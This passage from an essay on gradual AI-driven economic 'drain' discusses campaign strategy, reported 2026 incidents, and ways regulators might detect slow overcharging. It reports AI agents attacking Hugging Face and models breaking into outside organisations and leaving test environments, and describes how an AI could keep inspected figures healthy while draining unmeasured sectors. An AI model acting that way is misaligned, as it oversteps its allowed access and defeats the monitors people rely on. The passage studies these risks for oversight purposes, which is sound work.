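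Campaigners disagree about how to rouse the public in time. According to Astral Codex Ten, some favour a moderate message that keeps them on good terms with governments and companies, while MIRI thinks people might be ready to rise up against AI if someone put the case to them plainly. A plain case is easier to make about extinction than about a gradual loss, such as an extra half a per cent on freight charges.

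### How people responded in 2026

Events in 2026 partly tested these views. Employees of AI companies wrote a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier work after its models broke into outside organisations during tests. American states passed new AI laws, and leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

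Staff and legislators acted while AI was still doing little of the damage they feared, so this was far from the passive society that Jedlička criticises. Their response is roughly what he means by a reaction to an expected threshold. Some of the effort may have worked, since Anthropic's newer models left their test environments much less often than Mythos 5 did.

But the pauses were temporary, the companies later released more capable models, and no court can enforce a voluntary accord. Christiano's claim that anyone who slows down falls behind would explain why the companies did not stop for longer. One year is too short to tell whether these measures were the start of stronger control or the most that competition would allow.

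These responses are an even weaker guide to what people would do about a drain. The attack on Hugging Face had a known date, a victim that complained, and tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read. The company responsible could stop the agents and announce that it had done so. If the freight AI adds half a per cent to its charges every year, people would see no sudden change and find no errors in the invoices.

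Ordinary variation would also hide the drain. Suppose freight charges normally stray from their long-term trend by about 5 per cent in either direction. An extra half per cent a year would take about 19 years to add up to 10 per cent, twice that normal variation. By then, many hauliers would never have known the old prices.

### Measuring a drain before it is obvious

A comparison with a neighbouring country could reveal the overcharging much sooner. Fuel prices and recessions affect freight charges in both countries, so the gap between them might vary by only 1 per cent. Overcharging that grew by half a per cent a year would reach 2 per cent, twice the normal variation, in about four years. The comparison fails if the neighbouring country uses the same AI.

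A government should also record what the AI takes separately from the change in the stock. Separate records would have exposed the false recovery in the example with a ceiling of 100. For the ministry's skilled staff, this means counting how many leave and how many finish training, as well as how many remain. For energy and land, it means publishing the quantities households can afford, because GDP would also count whatever the AI buys for itself.

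Slower recovery from small shocks is another warning sign, because the stock in the example recovers more slowly the more the AI takes. Ecologists have studied this slowing as a sign that a lake or fishery is close to collapse. An inspector could check whether courts take longer after each successive strike to clear the extra cases. This requires years of records and several comparable shocks, and a court might also recover slowly because parliament cut its budget.

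Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that would each watch one sector and share what they found, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A small rise in freight charges, a slower court and a shortage of trained dispatchers might each seem unimportant to the office that recorded it, and the pattern would appear only when someone combined the records. She does not say where the danger thresholds lie, and a regulator would have to set them with very little evidence.

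An AI that knew which figures the inspectors watched could keep those figures healthy and take resources from parts of the economy they didn't measure. Christiano lists "appear to be prosperous" among the measurable goals that such systems would pursue. The inspectors would therefore need to collect their own data, change some of the measures without notice, and occasionally ask hauliers what had become harder to afford.
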